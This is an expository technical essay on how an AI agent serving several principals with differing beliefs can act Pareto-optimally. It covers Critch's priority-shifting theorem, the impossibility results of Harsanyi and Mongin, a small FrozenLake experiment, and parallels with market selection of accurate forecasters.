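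Both owners want the policy that favours one of them for a month, but with equal weights its total is lower than the present schedule's in both dry weather and rain. Any agent that ranks sure outcomes by that total and respects statewise dominance must therefore refuse the policy, whatever probabilities it assigns to the weather. With different positive weights, other stakes would produce the same conflict. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to more general preferences, where the agent has to ignore some principals unless there is a probability distribution that all the principals consider most plausible.

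Four other premises remain:

- *The value of an outcome does not depend on the state.* The weighted sum for Dick and Jane breaks this premise, since r is worth more there if E happens. Without it, Mongin shows, a weighted sum always satisfies the Pareto conditions, but the agent's preferences no longer determine a unique prior. If one adds enough structure to identify the prior again, compromises between two people exist only under very restrictive conditions, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found.
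- *The agent respects every preference the principals share.* Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation*, restrict the Pareto condition to options whose relevant probabilities the principals agree on, and get back a weighted sum of utilities and a weighted average of beliefs.
- *The agent can rank every pair of options.* An agent with an incomplete ranking can follow Dick and Jane where they agree and leave other pairs unranked.
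- *The principals' own beliefs count.* The agent can instead apply one forecast to everyone, as Pitis proposes. The robot would then turn down the policy that Alice and Bob asked for, on the grounds that at least one of them is wrong about the weather.

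## Pareto-optimal policies for principals who predict differently

Suppose a robot adds Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own forecast. It accepts a deal to serve only Alice for the next month if the afternoon is dry and only Bob if it rains, because the sum rises by 4 + 1 = 5. Once it has rained, however, Bob gains 10 and Alice loses 20 if the robot carries out the deal, so a robot that still weighed them equally would break it. To keep the deal, the robot has to give Bob more weight after rain than it gave him in the morning.

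Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that every Pareto-optimal policy acts as if it multiplied each principal's weight by the probability that principal's prior assigned to what the agent has since observed. Critch and Russell (2017) restated the theorem in *Servant of Many Masters*, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) gave a shorter proof and a small experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

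Critch's motive was shared control of AI systems. Two countries might build one powerful system together instead of racing to build two, but only if each expects the shared system to serve it better than one it builds alone. Critch explained in an interview with Filan (2020) that if a plan could be made better for both parties but isn't, it may be needlessly worse for one of them than its best alternative, and that party may then walk away.

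### A cake of unknown colour

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it in half. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The robot will see either a red cake or a green one, and neither Alice nor Bob cares which. Alice thinks the probability of red is 90 percent, while Bob thinks it is 10 percent.

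An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy to the even split, although one of them is certain to get no cake.

A robot with fixed weights cannot give both Alice and Bob 27. Let r be Alice's share of the total weight and 1 − r be Bob's. When the robot sees the cake, giving it to Alice is worth 30r, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and splitting it is worth 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20. None of these values depends on the colour, so the robot splits every cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives every cake to Alice if r is higher, and gives every cake to Bob if r is lower.

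At r = 1/3 or r = 2/3, two actions tie and the robot could use the colour to break the tie, a case Critch and Russell checked. At r = 1/3 the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice can never expect more than 20. If the robot splits red cakes and gives green ones to Bob, Alice expects 18 and Bob 29. That policy is Pareto optimal, but it doesn't give them the 27 each of the other bargain.

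### Two models of one task

To generalize the example, Critch describes each principal's outlook as a separate POMDP. The two POMDPs must have the same actions, the same possible observations and the same number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Everything else can differ, including which states each principal thinks the world can be in.

Utility is defined over the whole sequence of states, so it need not be a sum of rewards for single steps. The agent remembers everything it has observed and done. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's priors when they choose the policy, and that neither wants to revise their own in response.

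Alice and Bob give different probabilities to the observation "red", and these probabilities will shift the weights whatever the source of the disagreement. In *Servant of Many Masters*, they disagree about the colour of the cake itself. In the other two papers, they agree that there is a cake in the room but disagree about how it will look to the robot's sensors.

### From policies to a weighted sum

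Every policy yields a pair of numbers: Alice's expected utility in her POMDP and Bob's in his. The cake robot has nine policies that don't involve chance, since it can choose one of three actions for each colour. Five of them are Pareto optimal:

| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
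| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

The other four, which include splitting every cake, are worse for both principals than the policy that gives them 27 each.

The robot can also pick a policy at random before it starts and then stick to it. Alice and Bob agree about the odds of this draw, so each of them values the mixture at the average of the policies in it. On a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, mixing two policies produces every point on the straight line between them. The achievable pairs therefore form a convex polygon, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right boundary. Through any point on that boundary one can draw a line that leaves the whole polygon on one side. The slope of the line gives two weights, w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, for which the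 policy maximizes

w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂)

Here E₁ is the expectation under Alice's probabilities and E₂ is the expectation under Bob's. The geometry is the same as in the separating-hyperplane proof of Harsanyi's theorem. The only change is that each principal's expected utility is calculated with that principal's own probabilities.

If the weights add up to 1, the policy that gives each principal 27 is best whenever Alice's weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, so many different weights can lead to the same behaviour. At exactly 9/11, the policy ties with the one that gives Alice 29 and Bob 18, and the weights don't determine which of the two the robot follows. The theorem also doesn't specify which weights to use. Critch notes that even a policy that serves only one principal is Pareto optimal.

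### The hidden coin

The weighted sum ranks whole policies before the agent starts. To find out what the agent should do at a given moment, Critch merges the two POMDPs into a single one, called a POMDP mixture. In it, a coin flip that the agent never sees selects Alice or Bob for the entire run. With probability w₁ it selects Alice, so the world behaves as her POMDP describes and the agent's payoff is her utility. With probability w₂ it selects Bob, and the world and payoff follow his POMDP and utility instead.

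The agent's expected utility in the mixture is the weighted sum w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂). So a policy is Pareto optimal if, for some weights, it is the best policy for this single POMDP. The coin is a device for applying known results about one decision problem to a pair of them, so nobody has to believe in it.

What they know is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. A policy is best for a POMDP if and only if, after every history that can occur, its next action maximizes expected utility given that history and given what the policy does afterwards. One can therefore work backwards from the last step. Let h be a history made up of observations o and past actions a, and let x be a possible next action. The expected utility of x averages over the coin:

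P(Alice | h) E₁(U₁ | h, x) + P(Bob | h) E₂(U₂ | h, x)

Bayes' rule supplies the two probabilities. The chance that the coin came up "Alice" is proportional to its starting value w₁ times the probability that Alice's POMDP gives to the observations, with the agent's actions taken as given. The actions themselves are no evidence about the coin, because the agent chose them without seeing it. Leaving out a factor common to both terms, the agent chooses x to maximize

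w₁P₁(o | a) E₁(U₁ | h, x) + w₂P₂(o | a) E₂(U₂ | h, x)

This is the priority-shifting theorem. The agent judges how well an action serves each principal by using that principal's own model, updated on what the agent has observed. Principal j's current weight is wⱼPⱼ(o | a). Only the ratio of the weights matters, so if Alice's prior gave the observations twice the probability that Bob's did, her weight relative to his doubles. The same proof works for any number of principals.

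The result can also be explained without the coin. Before the agent starts, Alice's expected utility is a sum over everything the agent might observe, with what she expects to get in each case weighted by the probability her prior gives it. Alice gives the green cake a probability of one tenth, and Bob gives it nine tenths. Letting Bob have the green cake therefore lowers her expected utility only a little by her estimate and raises his a lot by his. The current weights change even though the starting weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed, because the current weights also include the probabilities Alice and Bob gave to what has actually happened.

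In the chores deal, equal starting weights become 0.2 for Alice and 0.7 for Bob once it rains (leaving out the common factor of ½). A month of serving only Bob is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 3 more than the old schedule, so the robot keeps the bargain. In dry weather, a month of serving only Alice is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 2 more than the old schedule. The two gains add up to the total gain of 5 that the couple expected in the morning.

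### An observation that does two jobs

The colour of the cake affects only the weights, because it doesn't change how much anyone enjoys the cake. Most observations also change what the principals expect from the agent's actions. Suppose the robot looks at the morning sky before it chooses between planting, which is worth 10 to Alice if the afternoon is dry and nothing if it rains, and cleaning, which is worth 10 to Bob in any weather. Alice and Bob agree that the sky is clear before 90 percent of dry afternoons and 20 percent of wet ones, but Alice puts the chance of a dry afternoon at 80 percent and Bob puts it at 30 percent.

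| | Clear sky | Dark sky |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by Alice's prior | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Probability by Bob's prior | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Alice's expected utility from planting, given the sky | 9.47 | 3.33 |
| Planting, multiplied by Alice's probability | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Cleaning, multiplied by Bob's probability | 4.1 | 5.9 |

With equal starting weights, the robot plants under a clear sky and cleans under a dark one. By their own priors, Alice expects 7.2 from this policy and Bob expects 5.9. If the robot kept the weights equal after looking at the sky, it would always clean, because even under a clear sky Bob's 10 exceeds Alice's 9.47. Always cleaning is also Pareto optimal, but it is the best policy only if Bob starts with at least about 64 percent of the weight, so a couple who had agreed on equal weights would not have agreed to it.

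### When a disagreement changes the action

A shift in the weights does not always change what the agent does. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's share of the weight from 0.5 to 0.9, which is above the 2/3 threshold where giving her the whole cake becomes better than splitting it. If Alice had given red a probability of 60 percent and Bob 40 percent, her share would rise only to 0.6, and the robot would still split the cake. Neither would object, because letting the colour decide would give each an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 from splitting.

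The threshold depends on how much the principals value half a cake. If they valued it at more than 27, the robot would still split the cake evenly under the original disagreement. The threshold also depends on the starting weights. With beliefs of 60 and 40 percent and a starting weight of 0.6 for Alice, a red cake raises her weight to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and she gets the whole cake. A green cake makes the weights equal, and the robot splits it.

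The threshold exists only because the robot has just three ways to divide the cake. If it could cut anywhere, and each person's utility were the logarithm of their share, the optimal division would give each person a share equal to their current weight. Even a disagreement of 51 to 49 percent would then change where the robot cuts.

Economists had studied divisible goods of this kind long before Critch. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) derives a sequential payout policy for a syndicate in a tractable special case, and shows that the syndicate acts like one individual whose risk preferences and probabilities combine those of its members. *Whom should we believe?* (Gollier, 2006) analyses a group whose members share risks efficiently. In each state, the group solves a "cake-sharing problem", in which the weight on each member's utility is a fixed number times that member's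 probability for the state. Members who tolerate more risk have more influence on the group's apparent beliefs. Suppose everyone considers two states equally likely except one member, who thinks the second is 1 percent more likely than the first. If that member has a quarter of the group's total risk tolerance, the group should act as if the second state were a quarter of a percent more likely.

Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, study such a group over many periods. In an efficient plan, the ratio between two investors' marginal utilities (what one more unit of consumption is worth to each) depends on the probability each investor's prior assigned to the events so far. A planner can therefore track only the ratio of these probabilities, the current state and the investors' current beliefs, instead of the full history.

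Critch suggested to Filan that the theorem had gone unproved until 2017 because hardly anyone worked on sequential decisions and differing beliefs together. But people in finance did, and they already knew the idea that efficient plans reward accurate priors. The POMDP version is more general in that Critch's agent can change the world, whereas Beker and Espino's investors divide up a supply of goods that they cannot influence. The agent's actions therefore help determine what it will observe and hence how the weights will move.

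### Shared beliefs and zero weights

When the principals have the same beliefs, P₁(o | a) and P₂(o | a) are equal for every sequence of observations and drop out of the comparison. The agent then maximizes the expectation of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ under their shared beliefs, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case. The weights also stay fixed if Alice and Bob disagree only about things that don't affect what the agent observes, but the agent still has to evaluate Alice's utility by her beliefs and Bob's by his.

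The theorem needs a small correction when one weight is zero, because the three papers define Pareto optimality differently. Critch uses weak Pareto optimality, as do Desai and colleagues. Under this definition, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is strictly better for both principals. Critch and Russell use a stronger definition, which also requires that no other policy is better for one principal and no worse for the other.

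Suppose half a cake were as good to Alice as a whole one. A robot with all its weight on Alice might still give her the whole cake, although it could give half to Bob without making her worse off. This policy maximizes the weighted sum, and no alternative makes both of them better off, so it is weakly Pareto optimal, but it does not meet the stronger definition. If both weights are positive, every policy that maximizes the sum meets the stronger definition, since helping one principal without hurting the other would raise the sum. Conversely, because the achievable pairs form a polygon, every policy that meets the stronger definition maximizes a sum with two positive weights. The theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* is therefore correct as long as one excludes zero weights. Excluding them also matters because a starting weight of zero stays zero however well that principal predicts.

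### Why the impossibility theorems still stand

The agent in the mixture maximizes expected utility, gives weight to both principals and respects every preference they share. It can do all three despite the impossibility theorems because the theorems assume that the agent's utility for an outcome is the same in every state. In the mixture, that utility depends on the coin. A whole cake for Alice is worth 30 if the coin came up "Alice" and 0 if it came up "Bob".

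The agent never sees the coin, but it sees events that are evidence about how the coin landed, and its values change as it updates on them. Suppose the coin is equally likely to land "Dick" or "Jane". Dick and Jane give the event E probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and the reward r is worth 0.1 to Dick and 0.4 to Jane. If E happens, the chance of "Jane" rises to 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = ¾, and r is worth ¼ × 0.1 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.325 to the agent. If E does not happen, the chance of "Jane" falls to 0.7/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.44, and r is worth about 0.23. Adding up Dick's and Jane's expected utilities gave the same two values (0.13/0.40 and 0.37/1.60). The values differ because the agent updates its beliefs about whose utility counts when it learns whether E happened.

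Unlike the averaging agent, this agent picks option A, which both Dick and Jane prefer, when A's chance of the best prize is raised to 4 percent. It values A at 0.084 and B at 0.080.

But the agent's beliefs and values are no longer separate. When it compares bets that pay the best prize, it acts as if E had a probability of 0.20. When the bets pay r, it acts as if the probability were 0.26, because Jane values r more and thinks E more likely. The agent therefore has no single forecast of E. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) calls beliefs aggregated in this way "policy-contingent beliefs" and shows that they have a drawback. A utilitarian planner who wants protection against errors in people's beliefs adopts one person's beliefs instead of combining everyone's. The planner can combine them only if people have different tastes and some beliefs in common.

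### How far state-dependent utility helps

Utility can also depend on the state for ordinary reasons that don't involve hidden coins. The standard example is life insurance, since money is not worth the same to a person in states where they live as in states where they die. In his paper on the insurer and the panel of experts, Mongin asks whether allowing for state-dependent utility removes the impossibility.

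If utilities can vary across states without restriction, the aggregate can still be Bayesian, but preferences no longer reveal beliefs, because they determine only the product of a state's probability and the utilities in that state. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.2 makes the same choices as someone who gives it 0.4 and cares half as much about what happens in the rain, provided the dry-weather utilities are adjusted to match. Mongin finds this solution unimpressive because the word "Bayesian" loses most of its meaning when preferences don't reveal beliefs.

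To recover the probabilities, Mongin uses a method that Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983. It requires a second set of preferences, which is how each person would rank the options if they held specified probabilities. Since these probabilities are known, the hypothetical rankings reveal the person's utilities in each state. Comparing these rankings with the person's actual preferences then reveals the probabilities they actually hold. Mongin concedes that people may find it meaningless to ask what they would prefer if they held different beliefs.

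If the aggregate must respect unanimity in both the actual and the hypothetical rankings, the impossibility returns, but it applies state by state. With two principals and Pareto indifference, for each state, either the agent's probability equals one of the principals' probabilities, or the agent and both principals have the same utilities there, apart from scale, direction and zero point, or both. Under strong Pareto, for each state, the principals must agree with each other on either its probability or their utilities there.

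For larger groups, Mongin's result covers any set of states in each of which the principals' utilities are affinely independent. One principal's beliefs then determine how the agent divides probability among those states. Mongin doubts that this independence holds in every state. For example, an adventurous holidaymaker and a quiet one may have different preferences among climbing, canoeing, picnicking and swimming in good weather, but both be indifferent among all four in bad weather.

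Without independence, real compromises can exist. One of Mongin's examples has three principals and three states. Each principal rules out a different state and gives the other two probability ½ each. The agent gives all three states probability ⅓, respects unanimity in both kinds of ranking, and copies neither the probabilities nor the utilities of any principal. Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility does not resolve the paradox, even though the impossibility becomes more local and needs stronger assumptions.

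The mixture for Dick and Jane fails the hypothetical part of Mongin's test. Suppose everyone took the probability of E to be ½. Dick and Jane would each be indifferent between receiving r only if E happens and receiving it only if E doesn't. But an agent that kept its values of 0.325 and 0.23 would prefer to receive r if E happens, even though neither principal considers r any better in that case. The difference between the two values reflects Jane's greater confidence in E, so it would have to disappear if she and Dick came to agree about E.

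Whether this is a defect depends on the agent's task. The insurer wants the panel to help it estimate how likely the insured events are, and a set of values that incorporates the experts' disagreements is a poor substitute for a forecast. If a couple wants a robot that never follows one policy when both of them would prefer another, the robot doesn't need its own forecast.

### Two readings of the shifting weights

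In one of Critch's two interpretations of the theorem, the agent settles bets between the principals. For example, Alice may be 90 percent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80 percent sure that they won't. Alice can then offer Bob more priority if they don't appear, in exchange for more priority for herself if they do. Both expect to gain. If the agent could settle another bet that both principals want, its policy is not Pareto optimal. The theorem describes the agent's policy once no such bets are left.

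The betting interpretation also explains why the agent will sometimes make an effort to learn things that neither principal cares about. If the cake arrives in a closed box and the robot never looks inside, the best it can do for both equally is an even split, worth 20 to each. If it looks, it can give each an expected utility of 27. Alice and Bob would both give up almost 7 units of utility to have the robot check the colour, although neither would give up anything for this information if the whole cake were already theirs.

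In Critch's other interpretation, the agent learns moral facts. The weights are its degrees of belief about a single hidden variable that determines both how the world works and which utility function is the right one. Desai and colleagues note that the agent's belief about the coin is its belief about which utility function is "correct" for the problem it faces. Critch calls this interpretation a bit unnatural, because the variable is a fiction that ties facts to values, and many people think that confuses "is" with "ought". But many people also feel that observing the world can answer moral questions. Critch suggests that if a person's mind worked roughly like a mixture of several outlooks, a shift towards the values of the outlook with the best predictions might feel to them like finding such an answer.

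Both interpretations lead to the same formula, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which is right. The moral interpretation is hard to believe in the cake example, where a red cake would have to be evidence that Alice's wishes are the right ones to serve. We also don't need it to explain how facts bear on moral questions. A person who learns that a well-meant policy hurts people can turn against it without changing their values. In the theorem, this kind of learning changes the expectations E₁ and E₂, before the weights are applied.

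The interpretations do differ over the starting weights. If the weights are beliefs about what is right, a good moral argument could be a reason to change them even after the agent has started work. If they are the terms of a bargain, Alice and Bob fixed them when they agreed on the policy, and only the agent's observations can shift priority between the two people.

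## How the principals' weights change over time

A principal's current weight, wⱼPⱼ(o | a), is a product with one factor for each observation. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the movement of the weights easier to follow. After n observations,

log(Alice's weight / Bob's weight) = log(w₁/w₂) + log(P₁(o₁)/P₂(o₁)) + … + log(P₁(oₙ)/P₂(oₙ))

Here P₁(oₜ) is the probability Alice's prior gives to observation t, given the agent's earlier observations and actions, and P₂(oₜ) is Bob's. The log ratio starts at the value the couple agreed on. It rises after an observation that Alice thought more likely than Bob did and falls after one she thought less likely.

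### The average drift

Suppose the robot watches repeated tosses of one coin. Alice expects 70 percent heads, Bob expects 50 percent, and they start with equal weights. Each head multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the coin really does land heads 70 percent of the time, the log ratio rises on average by

0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6 ≈ 0.082

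per toss. After 100 tosses it has typically risen by 8.2, which makes the ratio about 3,700 to 1.

This average is an example of a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far a forecast p is from the true probabilities q:

D(q, p) = q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + … + qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

The divergence is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. The average drift in Alice's favour is Bob's divergence from the truth minus Alice's. In the example, Alice's divergence is zero and Bob's is 0.082.

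Weight shifts to the principal whose forecast has the lower divergence from the true odds, even if both forecasts are wrong. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the average of Alice's and Bob's forecasts is exactly right, but the weights don't settle at equal values. Alice's divergence is 0.0226 and Bob's is 0.0201, so the weight drifts to Bob, although the ratio of the weights takes more than 900 tosses to change tenfold.

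Luck matters too, especially early on. With a 70 percent coin, 65 heads in 100 tosses put Alice ahead by only 54 to 1, while 75 heads put her ahead by about 260,000 to 1. Bob is ahead if 60 or fewer tosses land heads, which has a 2 percent chance of happening. The ratio of 3,700 to 1 is typical, but the average is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million to 1, because a few very lucky runs raise it.

A principal who is unsure of the odds can keep much more weight than one who is confident in the wrong odds. Suppose Bob gives equal prior probability to every possible bias of the coin and updates after each toss. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, Alice leads him by about 9 to 1, compared with 3,700 to 1 when he was certain the coin was fair. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, her lead is only about 87 to 1. If the coin were fair and gave 50 heads in 100 tosses, Bob would lead Alice by about 760 to 1.

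### Why both principals expect to gain

A single toss shows why Alice and Bob would both agree to shifting weights. If the weights always add up to 1, heads raises Alice's share from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2 = 0.583, and tails lowers it to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. By her own forecast, Alice expects a share of 0.7 × 0.583 + 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.521. By his, Bob expects a share of 0.5 × 0.417 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.521. These expected shares add up to more than 1 because Alice and Bob calculate them with different probabilities.

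Whatever the priors and starting weights, Alice expects her share to rise or stay the same. In Critch's construction, her share is the probability that the hidden coin selected her, given the observations. If her share is now w and will be W after the next observation, then the average of W under the mixture of the two models is w, because the expected value of an updated probability is its current value. By Bayes' rule, Alice's own probability for each observation is the mixture's probability multiplied by W/w. Her expectation of W is therefore the mixture's average of W², divided by w. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so her expectation is at least w²/w = w. It equals w only if Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible next observation.

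Alice's and Bob's expectations move far apart over many tosses. After 100 tosses, Alice expects a typical ratio of 3,700 to 1 in her favour. Bob, who is sure the coin is fair, calculates a drift of 0.087 per toss in the other direction and expects a ratio of about 6,100 to 1 in his favour.

The policy is attractive to a principal to the extent that it offers high expected utility, which depends on the starting weights and on what the agent can do. An expected rise in weight is not by itself a good reason to sign, since even a principal who starts with a weight of 0.01 expects that weight to rise.

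### Events a principal held impossible

If something happens that Alice's prior gave a probability of zero, her weight is multiplied by zero. It then stays at zero, as a starting weight of zero would, however good her earlier forecasts were. If Bob's prior also gave the event a probability of zero, both weights are zero, and the formula does not restrict what the agent does next.

A principal who gives an event even a small probability keeps some weight if it happens. Suppose Alice thinks that a robot's moves fail 1 percent of the time, and Bob thinks they fail 20 percent of the time. One failure divides the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 20. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, so she needs about 14 successes to make up for the failure. If she had given failure zero probability, one failure would have reduced her weight to zero, and no number of successes could restore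 it.

### The frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested a pair of priors of this kind in a modified version of FrozenLake, a small simulated grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. They put two goals on the grid and gave the agent two principals, again called Alice and Bob. Alice values the first goal and believes that moves always succeed. Bob values the second goal and believes that 20 percent of moves fail and leave the agent on an unintended neighbouring square. The agent always sees where it is, so it only has to infer whose model is right.

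The agent planned its route using point-based value iteration, which works out good actions for a sample of beliefs (331 in this case) and uses them to approximate the best action for every other belief.

In the first run, moves always succeeded. The agent set off towards Bob's goal. Each move multiplied the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and after eight moves the ratio was about six times its starting value. The agent then turned towards Alice's goal. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Alice's weight fell to zero and the agent went to Bob's goal.

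Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect from the agent along the way, since a principal who expects little may want to withdraw. From each configuration on the two paths, they ran 100 simulations in the losing principal's own model and averaged the rewards. In the first run, Bob's estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. It stayed high because, under Bob's model, a slip was likely soon, and one slip would have reduced Alice's weight to zero. In the second run, Alice could see at once that the agent would never reach her goal. But her estimates come from a model in which moves cannot fail, and one had just failed, so a real person would probably have given up that model by then.

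The experiment shows little more than that an approximate planner can reproduce the behaviour the theorem predicts. It uses one small grid and two priors, and a single slip refutes one of the priors. The agent was given both models and both sets of goals, whereas a real system would have to learn them from people who might misstate them. The evidence for the main result of Desai and colleagues is the proof, and one conference reviewer described the result as theoretical.

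### Markets that reward accurate beliefs

Economists had long asked a similar question about markets. The market selection hypothesis holds that markets favour good forecasters. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces this idea to writers such as Paul Cootner, who argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and pull prices towards true values.

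In the simplest case, traders' wealth follows the same formula as the agent's weights. Suppose one security pays a dollar if a coin lands heads and another pays a dollar if it lands tails. A trader whose utility is the logarithm of consumption divides the money they invest in proportion to their beliefs, so Alice puts 70 percent on heads and Bob 50 percent. If each invests one dollar, the price of the heads security is 60 cents, the average of their forecasts. Alice buys 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 of them and Bob buys 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The ratio of her wealth to his is therefore 1.4 after heads and, by the same calculation, 0.6 after tails.

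Blume and Easley (2006) point out in *The Market Organism* that wealth shares in such a market follow Bayes' rule. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs, which is the forecast of a Bayesian who treats those beliefs as hypotheses. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) finds the same weighted average for gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, provided they have no earlier bets outstanding.

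Traders may not have logarithmic utility, so a general result needs a different argument. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders with equal discount factors, meaning that they all give future consumption the same weight relative to present consumption. If some of them have correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation of a bounded economy, beliefs and discount factors alone determine who survives, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk.

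When events are independent draws from fixed probabilities q, the two factors combine into a survival index for each trader:

survival index = log β − D(q, p)

Here β is the trader's discount factor and p is their forecast. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption tends to zero.

In an efficient plan, the ratio between two traders' marginal utilities is the inverse of the ratio between their weights. If Alice's index is higher than Bob's, the ratio of her weight to his grows without limit, so the ratio of his marginal utility to hers must do the same. In a bounded economy, Alice cannot consume more than the total supply, so her marginal utility cannot fall below some positive level. Bob's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if his consumption approaches zero.

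Under this index, patience can also make up for bad forecasts. Suppose Alice knows that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time but has a discount factor of 0.90, while Bob still thinks it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.98. Alice's index is −0.105, lower than Bob's −0.102, so her share of the weight tends to zero and the price of heads converges to Bob's mistaken 50 cents.

### Where market selection fails

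If the economy can grow without limit, a trader can lose almost all their weight and still keep a large share of consumption. Suppose the value of an extra unit to each trader is e to the power of minus their consumption. The efficient plan then makes the gap between Alice's consumption and Bob's equal to the log of the ratio of her weight to his, and this log grows by 0.082 per period. If the supply is fixed, the log eventually exceeds it and Bob gets nothing. But if the supply grows by one unit per period, Bob keeps about 46 percent of it in the long run.

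Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that the hypothesis holds if the economy or the traders' relative risk aversion (their reluctance to gamble with a given percentage of their consumption) is bounded, and that it can't be extended much beyond these cases. Neither is bounded in the example.

A robot may also do a good deal for a principal who has almost no weight, even though that principal loses the conflicts. If the weights are 3,700 to 1 in Alice's favor, the robot will still clean the kitchen for Bob whenever Alice loses less than 1/3,700 of what Bob gains, measured on the utility scales that the couple used to set the weights.

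Selection can also fail if markets are incomplete, meaning that traders cannot bet on every event separately. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe optimists who bid up the price of an asset until traders with correct beliefs prefer to save less. That choice is rational, but it shrinks their share of wealth. An agent that applies the weight formula avoids this problem because it updates the weights directly from the forecasts, so no principal has to save or trade.

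Two traders can have equally high indices, for example if Alice expects 70 percent heads, Bob expects 30 percent, and the coin is fair. The log ratio of their weights then has no drift, but it moves up or down by 0.85 with every toss, and after 100 tosses it is typically about 8.5 from where it started. An agent would serve one of them almost exclusively for a long stretch, and later the other. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley find the same instability in markets, where each such trader consumes nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others. If there are more than three possible states, even a trader with the highest index may not survive. A trader vanishes if its beliefs, measured in log odds, lie in the interior of the range spanned by the beliefs of equally fit rivals.

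*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that when a market selects the most accurate trader, it also loses the accuracy it could have gained from balancing traders' opposite biases. The 60 percent coin was an example.

### Accuracy and profit in real markets

In practice, market selection depends on whether better forecasts earn money, and often they do not. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard where AI systems trade on their own forecasts. Every system lost money, although several forecast better than the market. Fees and the effect of a trader's own orders on the price partly explain the losses, but a good forecaster can lose money even without them.

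In one of their examples, an event has three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The forecaster has a smaller squared error than the market, but would lose an average of 28 cents per dollar staked by following the Kelly criterion. The forecaster would instead make an expected profit here by buying or selling each contract in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price. Gu and colleagues prove that this rule makes money whenever the forecaster has the smaller squared error and the market is liquid enough.

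With a shared agent, a principal's relative weight tends to rise when their forecasts are more accurate as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example, the market's forecast is better by that measure because the forecaster gave only 4 percent to the outcome that usually happens. If Alice made the forecaster's predictions and Bob made the market's, Alice's weight relative to Bob's would typically fall by almost half with each event, despite her smaller squared error. Two principals who agree to a Pareto-optimal policy also accept this measure, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that happens often.

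*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models trading strategies as competing populations. In the model, whether less rational traders persist depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's returns, and on the difference in the frictions the two groups face.

### Small errors and changing conditions

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) extends the market result to traders who learn in different ways. It compares Bayesians with traders who use no-regret algorithms, which need no prior and adjust to past results. A trader's regret is how far the logarithm of their wealth falls short of what the best fixed division of investments, chosen in hindsight, would have produced. The log ratio of two traders' wealth is the difference between their regrets plus a constant, so a trader survives only if their regret never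 exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. Regret that grows as slowly as the logarithm of time is normally considered excellent, but a trader with such regret does not survive against a Bayesian who started with a short list of hypotheses that included the truth. The open-minded Bob with his uniform prior is in this position, since his deficit grows slowly but without limit.

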